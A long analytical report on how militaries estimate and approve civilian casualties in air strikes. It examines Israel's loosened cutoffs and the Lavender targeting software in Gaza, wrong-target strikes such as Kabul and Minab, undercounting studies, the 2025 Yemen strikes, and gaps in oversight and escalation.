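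The military also removed a separate limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger in a day. A cutoff for single strikes doesn't limit that total. With a cutoff of 20 and no daily limit, an officer could approve ten strikes in one day that each endangered 20 civilians, 200 in all, without asking a superior.

The high command approved a few strikes on senior Hamas leaders, knowing that the strikes could endanger about 100 civilians. Israel Hayom's *NY Times report says IDF expanded civilian risk protocol after Oct. 7* (2024) puts the number at more than 100. From November 2023 the military tightened the rules again and halved the number of civilians who could be put at risk in strikes on low-level targets, which implies a cutoff of about 10. The rules remained much looser than before the war.

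The Israeli military also fired fewer "roof knocks", warning shots that give residents time to leave. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll* describes a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, who survived an Israeli attack in 2014 after receiving warnings meant for civilians. In this war the military struck without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby. The case shows how the warnings had protected civilians and why commanders disliked them, since they also let targets escape.

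+972 Magazine's *Lavender*, an investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, had reported similar figures in April 2024. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. Two said the army had accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, where previously it had accepted none. An officer identified as B. said the number was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and later rose again. For battalion and brigade commanders, the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions. One source said it accepted about 300 for the 17 October strike that killed Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander.

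| Period | Target | Civilians at risk per strike | Approver | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Gaza wars | Most targets | 0; sometimes 5, rarely 10 | – | New York Times |
| From 7 October 2023 | Many kinds, including ordinary fighters | Up to 20 | Mid-ranking officers | New York Times |
| First weeks of the war | Junior fighters | 15 or 20; for a time, 5 | Officers, without special permission | Anonymous officers |
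| From November 2023 | Low-level targets | About 10 | – | Calculated from the New York Times report of a halving |
| October to December 2023 | Senior commanders | About 100 or more; about 300 in one case | High command | New York Times; for 300, one anonymous officer |

These figures aren't directly comparable with American cutoffs, which count both deaths and injuries. Some accounts describe the Israeli figures as civilians killed, and others as civilians put at risk. An Israeli limit of 20 is looser than an American limit of 20 if it counts only deaths, but it may be stricter if it counts everyone at risk, because some of those people would escape unhurt.

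The general change is well established, because the military acknowledged to the New York Times that it had altered its rules of engagement. The figure of 20 appears in both investigations, though some of the same officers may have spoken to both. The account of the number dropping to five comes only from B.

Named sources mostly described the results of the strikes. Amro Al-Khatib lived in the camp where Nofal died. He could not know how many deaths the officers had expected, but he said the bombing destroyed 16 to 18 houses, and he recalled about 50 bodies and 200 wounded on the first day alone.

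Israeli officials disclosed a good deal about the decision to bomb the Jabalia refugee camp from the air on 31 October 2023. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* gives a toll of at least 126 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters. Within hours the military announced that it had killed Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas battalion commander. A spokesman later said that the aircraft had aimed between buildings to destroy tunnels underneath, and that the collapse of nearby buildings "cannot be avoided".

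Lattimer takes these statements at face value and infers what the planners must have known. The camp had more than 110,000 registered refugees in 1.4 square kilometres, many of whom had visibly stayed, and two of the craters were consistent with 2,000-pound bombs. Any competent estimate would therefore have been very high. He concludes that Israel accepted several times as many casualties as the United States or Britain did in any operation against Islamic State, which seems fair for this strike. But he also puts the gap at "several orders of magnitude", which is far too much, because the toll at Jabalia was eight or nine times the estimate of 14 or 15 that required General Gersten to wake General Austin.

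### How Lavender nominated people

Attacking ordinary fighters at home was difficult because Israeli intelligence hadn't routinely tracked them before the war. To target a senior commander, an officer used to cross-check the evidence of the man's role, find his house and establish when he was there. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen people but not for tens of thousands.

According to +972's sources, the army turned to Lavender, software that gives almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers feed it data about known members, and it searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for characteristics those members share.

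Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) says the technique is probably "positive unlabeled learning". The training data mark some people as members and leave everyone else unmarked, so the software has no confirmed civilians to learn from. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that a person's rating might rise if they belong to a chat group with a known militant or frequently change phones or addresses. In a war that displaces most of the population, many civilians will change phones or addresses frequently.

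Officers choose the rating above which a man becomes a potential target. B. said the system produced 37,000 names at its peak, but the total depended on "where you set the bar". On days when targets ran short, officers lowered the bar, and at times the list filled up with police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the developers had included civil defence workers among the "Hamas operatives" in the training data, which would make the software more likely to pick out civilians with similar habits.

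About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names. They judged that 90% of the people named belonged to Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the evidence behind each name. For junior targets, the officers said, the only remaining check was to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks.

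B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. The check would detect when a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not when he had given it to his son or brother, and B. said most mistakes were of the second kind. A separate collateral damage assessment still had to follow.

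If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were not members. The true share could well have been higher when officers lowered the threshold, because that added people with weaker evidence against them. These errors also make the casualty estimate wrong, because a man whom Lavender wrongly marks is a civilian, but the estimate counts him as the target. Killing him or anyone near him brings no military advantage.

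Even so, a simple calculation suggests that the errors were not the main cause of civilian deaths. Suppose officers bomb 100 homes, each with one marked man and ten civilians inside, and everyone dies. If every marked man is a fighter, the strikes kill 1,000 civilians and 100 fighters. If ten of the men are not fighters, the strikes kill 1,010 civilians and 90 fighters, which raises civilian deaths per fighter from 10 to about 11.2. Nearly all of the civilian deaths result from bombing the homes, because the ten civilians in each home die whether or not the marked man is a fighter.

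Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the phones of men marked as targets and alerted an officer when one of the men entered his family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. One of +972's sources said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. A different system, the Gospel, generates lists of buildings to attack.

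The choice of weapon raised the toll further. Three officers said that they attacked Lavender's junior targets only with unguided bombs, to save the expensive guided ones, and that this usually destroyed the whole house.

### How officers estimated who was at home

B. said that in the first week "you didn't really count people" in each house, because nobody could tell whether they were home. So there was no real estimate to compare with the cutoff, as in the west Mosul strike.

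Later the military often used what the New York Times called a crude statistical model. It relied mainly on estimates of mobile phone use instead of extensive surveillance of a single building. Human Rights Watch describes a related system that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and tracked more than a million phones through the masts they connected to. Officers told journalists that the system helped them decide what they could do in each area and with which weapons.

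In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data on all 620 blocks in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The data, apparently published by mistake, included civilian movements, a running total of attacks, and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm where the data came from or how they were used, but they resembled what journalists had described of these methods.

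A simple model of this kind would multiply a building's prewar population by the share of the area's phones that were still active. If a quarter of the phones remained active, a building with 80 residents would get an estimate of 20 and fall within a cutoff of 20. But families tend to leave or stay together, so the building might be empty, or all 80 residents might be there with relatives from elsewhere. Israel had also cut off Gaza's electricity, so many phones were probably dead. The model could hardly distinguish a dead phone from one whose owner had left, which would make its estimate too low.

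### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects most of the officers' account. In a full statement to the Guardian, which had asked about the same system, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) made these points:

- Hamas systematically uses civilians as human shields and fights from homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities. The IDF directs its strikes only at military targets, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, and investigates exceptional incidents.
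- It has no artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack".
- Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the IDF's own additional restrictions.
- Any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. The IDF's legal policy on this did not change during the war.
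- Commanders must assess the expected advantage and the expected collateral damage for each target individually, and do not make these assessments by category. They use several methods to estimate the damage and don't attack when it would be excessive. The law judges them on what they knew beforehand.
- Planners choose munitions with regard to nearby civilians and infrastructure. Unguided bombs are standard in developed armed forces, and Israeli aircraft calculate a precise release point for them. A clear majority of the munitions used in strikes are guided.
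- The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Eight months later the military sent the New York Times a reply of about 700 words. The military accepted that its rules of engagement had changed but said its methods had consistently complied with the law. It called the war "unprecedented" and argued that such conditions affect the choice of military objectives and which precautions are feasible.

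The two replies are consistent with each other, since a military can change its rules without changing its view of who is a lawful target. The claim about guided munitions may also be true. CNN reported an American intelligence estimate that about 45% of the munitions were unguided, which leaves a slim majority guided.

The military's denial that it uses any system to identify fighters is harder to accept. In February 2023 the officer in charge of data science in its signals intelligence unit presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The officer stressed, as the military does now, that people make the final decision. So a tool of this kind almost certainly exists, and the dispute is about how much human judgement was applied to its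 results.

On that point, the official procedure and the anonymous testimony contradict each other. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but accepts that outsiders can't fully check the reports without access to the systems. After briefings by the IDF, Wald, Corn and other retired American commanders concluded that it had complied with the law overall. Such briefings are better evidence of the procedure than of how officers applied it. The testimony comes from six officers, too few to represent the whole military, and their anonymity makes it hard to check how much each of them saw.

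B. also said that when the number fell to five, attacking became "really difficult", because "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". He didn't mention asking a superior for permission to exceed it, which is what a cutoff is supposed to make an officer do. If his account is right, his unit let the cutoff decide. It attacked without weighing the case when expected civilian deaths were under 15, and later held back when they were over five. That supports the critics who say a cutoff becomes an allowance, but it also supports Woods's view that a lower cutoff protects civilians.

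### Which change mattered most

Within a few weeks, Israel raised the cutoffs, let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, relied on weaker estimates and attacked many more kinds of target. Nobody can fully separate the effects of these changes, but their timing rules out some explanations.

Lavender can't account for all the early deaths, because the looser order came on the first afternoon and officers received general permission to rely on Lavender's lists only about two weeks later. One source, E., said that the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only for the first week or two and ended mainly to save bombs. Another said that tens of thousands of names were added to the tracking systems a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades entered Gaza. These accounts are hard to reconcile, so Lavender's share of the deaths is very uncertain.

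The pace of the bombing clearly mattered. The military fired about 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months. The weekly rate fell from roughly 4,300 to fewer than 900. Gaza's health ministry recorded some 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, or 2,500 a week, and the rate was probably 800 to 1,000 a week over the following four months. If halving the cutoff for low-level targets had been the main cause of this fall in deaths, deaths should have fallen faster than munitions, but they seem to have fallen more slowly. This is only a rough check, because the periods don't match and the deaths include fighters and people killed in ground combat.

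The higher cutoffs also had a visible effect. Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as in any comparable period it had documented anywhere. Together, those strikes killed at least 2,040 people. Mid-ranking officers who estimated the casualties correctly could not have approved most of them under the old limits.

But many people died in smaller groups. UN figures for the first month show that 6,120 of the dead belonged to 1,340 families, an average of fewer than five per family. Several families can die in one building, so this isn't an average per strike. Still, it suggests that the decision to attack men at home mattered even where the toll was far below 20. In the first weeks of the war, Israeli officials also acknowledged anonymously that they had hit targets they would not previously have thought valuable enough to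 justify the risk to civilians, according to a New York Times report quoted by Just Security.

The most important change was probably the decision to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing as a target in his own home. It depended on the higher cutoff, because a limit of zero would have ruled out almost any attack on a man surrounded by his family. It also depended on letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes, because a few generals could hardly have considered thousands of them one at a time. Lavender supplied names faster than analysts could have. The reported strikes that endangered 100 people or more are different, because the high command approved those itself.

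The Irish Examiner's *Revealed* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a classified Israeli intelligence database listed 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead since the war began, when the overall toll had reached 53,000. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* bases its 83% figure on those numbers. The army confirmed that the database exists, which makes this some of the best documentary evidence available. The database may omit unidentified fighters, which would make the civilian share lower. But Israeli officials had generally claimed one or two civilian deaths for every fighter killed, and even a ratio of two to one would require about 17,700 dead fighters, about twice as many as the database lists.

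The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) uses data from the conflict monitor ACLED to report an even higher civilian share of deaths for the months after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025. According to +972's sources, the mass bombing of junior fighters in their homes had ended more than a year earlier. The cutoffs of October 2023 therefore can't explain these later deaths, some of which may not have resulted from planned air strikes.

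## Whether estimates match the deaths that follow

A casualty cutoff can sort strikes sensibly only if the estimated deaths are related to the actual deaths. Marc Garlasco complained that in more than 20 years he had not seen the Pentagon check this, and the public evidence mostly supports him. Researchers have often compared an armed force's count of the dead with outsiders' counts, but they have rarely been able to compare either with the estimate made before the strike, because forces almost never release it.

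### Three kinds of error

An estimate can be wrong because planners chose the wrong target, such as a family's house they thought held fighters. Planners can also have the right target but not know that civilians are in or beside it. Or they can know who is there but misjudge the weapon's effects, for example because it sets off explosives on the ground.

Each error needs a different remedy. Longer surveillance and better population tables help find unseen civilians, and better blast models help predict weapon effects. These improvements do little about a wrong target, because the casualty formula assumes the target was identified correctly. The Joint Chiefs of Staff stated in a 2015 instruction that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentification. If that is right, even a perfect formula would not prevent most of them.

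### Wrong targets in Kabul and Minab

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the American evacuation of Kabul, military analysts followed a white Toyota for about eight hours, believing its driver was preparing an attack for the local branch of Islamic State. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he loaded into the car held water. A drone crew fired a missile when he reached his family's courtyard, killing him and nine others, seven of them children. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and noted that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch.

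Misidentification, the usual explanation for the Kabul strike, accounts for only part of what went wrong. Even if Ahmadi had been a bomber, the missile would have killed seven children whom the strike team had not noticed.

The choice of the wrong target seems to explain all the deaths in Minab, in southern Iran. American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school there on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. Researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. They were 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly struck the school and 12 other structures in the neighbouring compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. This suggests that the missile hit the point its planners had chosen. A UN fact-finding mission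 also concluded that the United States had aimed a Tomahawk missile at the school, and called the attack a war crime, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

The school had once been part of the compound, and American databases still listed the building as a naval facility. An analyst flagged the change in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, but the people choosing targets never saw the note. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, cites American press reports that the analyst had recorded the change in a system with no link to the military's main intelligence database, and that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

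In a second account, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting software had repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts may be true, since the note concerned one building and the warnings seem to have concerned old intelligence in general, but they describe different failures. Engineers can fix the problem of a lost note by connecting two databases. If officials knew the intelligence was old and went ahead, they accepted a risk without knowing how large it was.

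Wes Bryant, a former special operations controller who called in thousands of strikes, told The Intercept (2026) that forces commonly use outdated imagery, but only as a starting point, and that they should then corroborate it and look for civilians as close to the time of the strike as possible. The public still doesn't know whether anyone warned the commander about the age of the Minab imagery, as the 2015 instruction would have required.

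Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the cause was probably a common wartime human error rather than new technology, although investigators later also blamed some staff for relying too heavily on AI-assisted targeting software. A second reviewer might not have helped much. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that people with the same outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones.

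Nobody has released a pre-strike casualty estimate for Minab. If planners believed the building was a naval facility, they would have treated the people inside as part of the target. They could then have applied the method correctly and estimated zero casualties, even though the strike killed more than 150 people.

The military has also been slow to examine the outcome. Within a week of the strike, staff had completed the first two stages of the standard damage assessment, which establish whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Cohen reported for CNN that leaders then delayed ordering the third stage, in which intelligence analysts review all the available imagery and other evidence. The government had still not released any findings when the Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the attack more than 120 days later. In October, senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the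 internal report until after the November elections, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

### Unseen civilians in Mosul and a second explosion in Hawija

In March 2017, a coalition bomb killed its intended targets, two snipers, in the al-Jadidah district of west Mosul. It also led to the deaths of 105 civilians, the figure the United States eventually accepted, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

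Military documents described by Defense Daily help explain why the general who approved the strike did not know about them. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the information available before the strike conflicted on whether the risk to civilians was high.

The belief that the building was probably empty of civilians also seems to have affected the choice of weapon. The strike cell could use versions of its guided bombs that cause less collateral damage, but its director said it typically reserved them for schools, mosques, hospitals and similar places. For this strike it used an ordinary 558-pound bomb with a delay fuze, which protects people nearby but not those inside the target, where a hundred people were sheltering.

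The American investigation found that the bomb had set off explosives planted by Islamic State. So the officers had failed both to detect the civilians and to foresee the second explosion. Far fewer people would probably have died if they had made only one of these errors.

John Emery, who has written about the ethics of casualty estimation, told Defense Daily that American forces had been negligent and had assumed away a high probability of civilian casualties. They were in a hurry because the snipers were threatening Iraqi troops nearby, but two days without video was a reason to trust the earlier surveillance less. Larry Lewis, who studies civilian casualties at CNA, sees a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings kill civilians nobody anticipated when approving the strike.

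Planners expected no civilian casualties at Hawija. Because the estimation method leaves out secondary explosions, an analyst could have applied it perfectly and still failed to predict any of the deaths.

The American investigator cited thirteen other attacks on bomb factories, none of which caused a disaster, but thirteen is too few to be reassuring. If each attack had a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the thirteen would. A commander who had been told that no disaster had happened so far, but that the risk could be as high as 20%, might have asked for a different plan.

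### What the broader studies found

*The Uncounted*, a 2017 New York Times Magazine article by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal, came closest to showing how often estimates fail, which single disasters can't show. Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq after Islamic State had lost the territory, and systematically traced about a hundred strikes in three areas. One strike in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate of one in 157 implied by the coalition's own figures.

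Chance alone can't explain that gap. With about a hundred strikes and a rate of 20%, the 95% confidence interval is about 12% to 28%, and even 12% is 19 times the coalition's rate. A bigger concern is that the three areas may not represent the whole campaign.

Their survey also compares two counts made after the strikes, so it doesn't directly test the estimates. Commanders could approve some strikes that they expected to harm civilians, especially from late 2015. But the estimates could have been accurate only if planners expected deaths in roughly one in five strikes, and nothing the coalition said publicly suggests that they did.

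In 2021 Khan published a second investigation in the New York Times, based on more than 1,300 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties. One concerned a strike near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in July 2016. American special operations forces reported killing 85 fighters, and the military later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among them. Khan concluded that the strike had instead killed more than 120 villagers.

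According to Khan, the military's assessments attributed only 4% of cases to misidentification, but at the sites she visited it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. In the 2017 survey, she and Gopal found no discernible Islamic State target near about half of the strikes that killed civilians.

These figures are hard to reconcile with one another, or with the Joint Chiefs' view that most incidents involve misidentification. The kind of war may explain part of the difference, because crews bombing occupied buildings in a city, as at al-Jadidah, can easily have the right target and still fail to detect the families inside. Another part may be that the military rarely learned it had hit the wrong people unless somebody went to the site and asked. Misidentification probably causes a large share of the deaths, but the evidence doesn't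 seem strong enough to say that it caused most incidents in the war against Islamic State.

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, produced the fullest study of the military's procedures after Congress required the Pentagon to commission one. For *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, McNerney, Tarini and colleagues (2022) interviewed more than 80 officials, military planners, operators and staff of non-governmental organisations, and analysed strike data and casualty files. They cite a 2018 Joint Staff review, which found that the Pentagon learned of 58% of the civilian casualties it identified for 2015 to 2017 through outside reports from journalists, residents and monitoring groups.

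McNerney and colleagues also found that the military's records were sometimes incomplete, and that forces could not always reconstruct what had happened in an operation. Investigators treated each incident separately. People involved in a strike often never saw the investigation's results, so an analyst who had wrongly judged a house to be empty might not learn of the mistake.

The 2010 Joint Civilian Casualty Study, by Sarah Sewall and Larry Lewis, had already found that many investigation reports left out information needed for learning. Lewis also co-wrote the RAND study, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be from separate teams. But Khan worked independently, both from the files and on the ground, and found much the same pattern.

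RAND researchers also studied the battle for Raqqa, where Amnesty International and Airwars attributed more than 1,600 civilian deaths to the coalition. By April 2019 the coalition had accepted 159. Estimates can go wrong in such a battle because staff judge each strike separately while damage accumulates across the city. As buildings collapse, the people who remain crowd into those still standing. The figures in a population table could be accurate in the first week and far too low by the tenth, and a planner using them would repeat the error in every estimate.

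### Why official and independent counts differ

The main difficulty is that aircrews can't see inside buildings. McNerney and colleagues call this an inherent problem of air campaigns, particularly for strikes on buildings. A pilot can report that a house collapsed but not how many people were inside.

The military and outside monitors also use different sources. Some monitoring groups interview survivors and visit sites, while others rely heavily on local media. The military has planning records, surveillance video and intelligence that outsiders lack. The Pentagon fairly argues that outside information on its own can be incomplete or inaccurate. But McNerney and colleagues found that officials had not sought enough of it before dismissing reports as not credible. They also found that the military in practice required more proof than its official standard, under which a report needs only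 to be more likely than not to be true.

Counts can also differ because people disagree about who qualifies as a civilian, which better surveillance would not settle. The Pentagon leaves out of its civilian counts people who have lost their protection by taking part in hostilities. Since September 2025 American forces have killed more than 200 people in attacks on boats at sea, according to the Thai news site Thairath. The US government calls the targets narco-terrorists, while human rights groups call the attacks unlawful killings. The military recorded no civilian casualties in that region for 2025.

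### The Yemen strikes of 2025

From March to May 2025, the United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. In August 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, sent Congress its *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*. In it, the department accepted that three of these strikes, all in April 2025, had killed 153 civilians and injured 243. It had acknowledged two civilian deaths for all of 2024, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

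| Strike | Civilians killed | Civilians injured |
|---|---|---|
| Sanaa, 6 April | 5 | 25 |
| Ras Isa port, 17 April | 80 | 171 |
| Saada, 28 April | 68 | 47 |
| Total | 153 | 243 |

The department's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in Saada, but the text of its report reverses the two numbers. The totals match the table. If the text is right, the three strikes killed 132 people and injured 264. A discrepancy of 21 deaths in an official report of a few pages is reason to doubt how carefully it was prepared.

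Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents. *Pentagon Admits To Committing Major Civilian Massacres in Yemen Last Year* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the Yemen Data Project, another monitoring group, counted at least 238 dead and 467 injured. But Airwars's counts are close to the military's for the strikes on which the military has ruled. Airwars recorded at least 84 deaths at Ras Isa, where the official figure is 80, and initially three or four at Sanaa, where the official figure is five.

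Most of the gap therefore comes from other incidents. If the official figures for the three strikes are about right, the rest of Airwars' total is roughly 70 deaths in 27 or more smaller incidents. In February 2026 US Central Command was still assessing 15 reports from Yemen. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) puts the number of incidents under investigation at 18, which matches the 15 in Yemen plus three in Africa. Hunke, Karlshoej-Pedersen and Zahn (2026) similarly complain in *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* that the military has not accounted for dozens of people who died in 2025.

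The close agreement on the three large strikes is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both counts may rest partly on the same local reports. Airwars had referred all three strikes to the military, whose assessors used open sources along with intelligence and imagery. The assessors interviewed no witnesses and visited no sites, because the area was contested.

Neither the department nor Airwars gives a casualty estimate made before any of these strikes, and none appears to be public. Central Command said at the time of the Ras Isa strike that it wanted to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue, and that the "strike was not intended to harm the people of Yemen" (Associated Press, *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen*, 2026). Most of the dead worked at the port, and the most important open question is whether planners included such workers in their estimate. If planners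 followed the 2015 method and treated the port as dual-use, they would have counted its workers as civilians and probably produced a large estimate, which a senior person then approved. If they treated it as purely military, they could have left the workers out.

Emily Tripp, who runs Airwars, called the Ras Isa strike a "monumental mistake". Calling it a mistake assumes that the planners did not expect the deaths. If the file contains an estimate of 80 deaths, the estimate was accurate and the dispute is about whether anyone should have approved the strike. The Saada strike, which hit a detention centre for migrants, raises the different question of whether planners knew what the building was.

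### What a fair test would need

No armed force is publicly known to compare its estimates systematically with what happens afterwards. The 2010 joint study urged the US military to validate its estimation tools against real data. In a 2018 follow-up, Lewis and his co-author wrote that the formal process "has never been calibrated with real world data". The Air Force said in 2019 that the services had to use a program called DCiDE for collateral damage analysis, but the Pentagon has released nothing on how well the program works.

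Less is known about other forces. Israel's military says it estimates civilian harm in several ways, but it has not published a comparison of its estimates with the deaths that followed. For years Britain acknowledged only one civilian death from its air war against Islamic State, so it had almost no acknowledged deaths to compare with its estimates.

Such a comparison can easily mislead. Suppose a force carries out 1,000 strikes, each with an estimate of one casualty. In reality 900 strikes harm nobody and the other 100 each kill or injure ten people. The estimates are right on average, but an investigator could reach very different conclusions from partial information:

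| What the investigator sees | Estimated casualties | Recorded casualties | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the strikes and all the harm | 1,000 | 1,000 | Accurate |
| Only the 100 strikes that harmed someone | 100 | 1,000 | Ten times too low |
| All the strikes, but the harm from only 10 of them | 1,000 | 100 | Ten times too high |

The strikes in Kabul, al-Jadidah, Hawija and Minab are well known because so many people died. Looking only at such cases would make almost any method of estimating deaths seem far too optimistic. Relying on the military's own count has the opposite effect, because each death it misses makes the estimates look more cautious than they were.

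A fair test would therefore start with a random sample of all strikes. It should include those that analysts rated "low" at the first four levels, where the commander never receives a casualty figure. Investigators who had no part in the strikes would then go to each site and count the injured as well as the dead, because the American estimate covers both. They would also need:

- the estimate before rounding, since an analyst who rounds half a casualty up to one has doubled it;
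- the assumptions about who was in each building, so that they can tell a bad headcount from a bad casualty factor;
- a record of the weapon, fuze, aimpoint and time that the crew actually used;
- separate results for wrong targets, which would otherwise make the casualty formula look worse than it is.

Commanders would still want the combined figure, because an officer who sees an estimate of zero needs to know how often strikes with that estimate have killed civilians, whether the analyst or someone else made the error.

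The sample also has to be large, because rare disasters account for so much of the harm. If one strike in 1,000 kills 100 people, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no such strike. Investigators could reduce the problem by sampling a larger share of the strikes on city buildings and adjusting the totals to account for it. In Mosul and Raqqa they could have reached the sites once the fighting ended, as Khan and Gopal did in northern Iraq. Reaching sites is much harder in Houthi territory or in Iran.

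Even a modest test of the estimates would be useful. McNerney and colleagues recommended that the military's assessments after strikes give a range of civilian casualties instead of one number. If estimates had ranges too, a commander might learn that strikes with an estimate of 8 had usually caused between 0 and 25 casualties. If the cutoff were 10, the commander would then have good reason to ask for more surveillance before treating the strike as routine.

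### The Pentagon's reasons and Lewis's reply

The Pentagon has never fully explained in public why such statistics are lacking. When Defense Daily asked about the method, Central Command replied that it was neither an algorithm nor a computer program but a "deliberate process employed by trained analysts". This reply describes who makes the estimates but not how accurate they are.

Collateral damage estimates can be tested for whether they are cautious and whether strikes with higher estimates do more harm. A better argument for discounting a mismatch between an estimate and a death toll is that the Joint Chiefs designed the estimate to be cautious and warned against reading it as a precise count. But under the rules of engagement, the same number determined who could approve a strike.

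Secrecy also makes the comparison harder for outsiders, who have neither the weapon and population tables nor the department's planning data and intelligence. The need for secrecy may justify withholding individual files, but it doesn't explain why the military couldn't run the comparison internally and publish an average.

Lewis offered a plainer explanation in 2021: "there is no proponency for this kind of work, and no dedicated resources". No office has the job of pressing for it. He pointed out that Defense Secretary Mattis had approved the 2018 review of civilian casualties, and that very little had happened since. He also argued that commanders could gain from a test, because if it showed that the method overestimated casualties in some situations, they could carry out strikes they were needlessly holding back.

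The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence could later have taken on the job, but by the end of September 2025 it had nine permanent staff, down from 40, according to its annual report as cited by Thairath.

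## Whether escalation works as a check

A casualty cutoff restrains a force only if strikes above it go to someone more senior who sometimes changes what happens. Several of the most harmful American strikes since 2003 never went up for review, and in the best-known accounts of requests that did, senior officials approved every one. These approvals are weaker evidence against escalation than they seem, because outsiders rarely know what planners had already changed or dropped before asking.

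A strike can avoid higher review because the rules exempt it, because a unit stretches an exemption to cover it, or because someone falsifies the estimate or the record. The evidence is solid for exemptions and fairly strong for stretching, while falsification is mostly alleged.

### Strikes that the rules exempt

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld for any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. But the requirement did not cover strikes the military considered time-sensitive, according to Jehl and Schmitt (2004), in *Errors Are Seen in Early Attacks on Iraqi Leaders*. That category included every attack on a list of Iraq's most wanted leaders. American aircraft made 50 such attacks in a month and killed none of the leaders. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* examined four of the attacks, which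 had killed 42 civilians. A Defense Department source told Human Rights Watch that Central Command had not made adequate collateral damage estimates for all the leadership strikes because it thought it had no time.

The cutoff might not have caught these strikes even without the exemption. The deadliest of the four killed an estimated 18 people, so even a perfect forecast of deaths would have been well under 30, although a forecast that also counted the injured might not have been. The bigger problem was finding the targets. Planners often relied on the position of a satellite phone, which was accurate only to within 100 metres, so the caller could have been anywhere within 31,400 square metres. A sceptical reviewer might have objected to that, but President Bush himself approved the war's opening strike, on a farm where the CIA believed Saddam Hussein was in an underground bunker. Inspectors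 later found that the bunker did not exist.

The exemption for self-defence covers far more strikes. Waldman and Paradis (2022) write in *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* that deliberate strikes typically need at least 24 hours of preparation, and that dynamic strikes go through a shortened version of the same process. They add that self-defence strikes are not explicitly part of the process and often go ahead without a collateral damage estimate.

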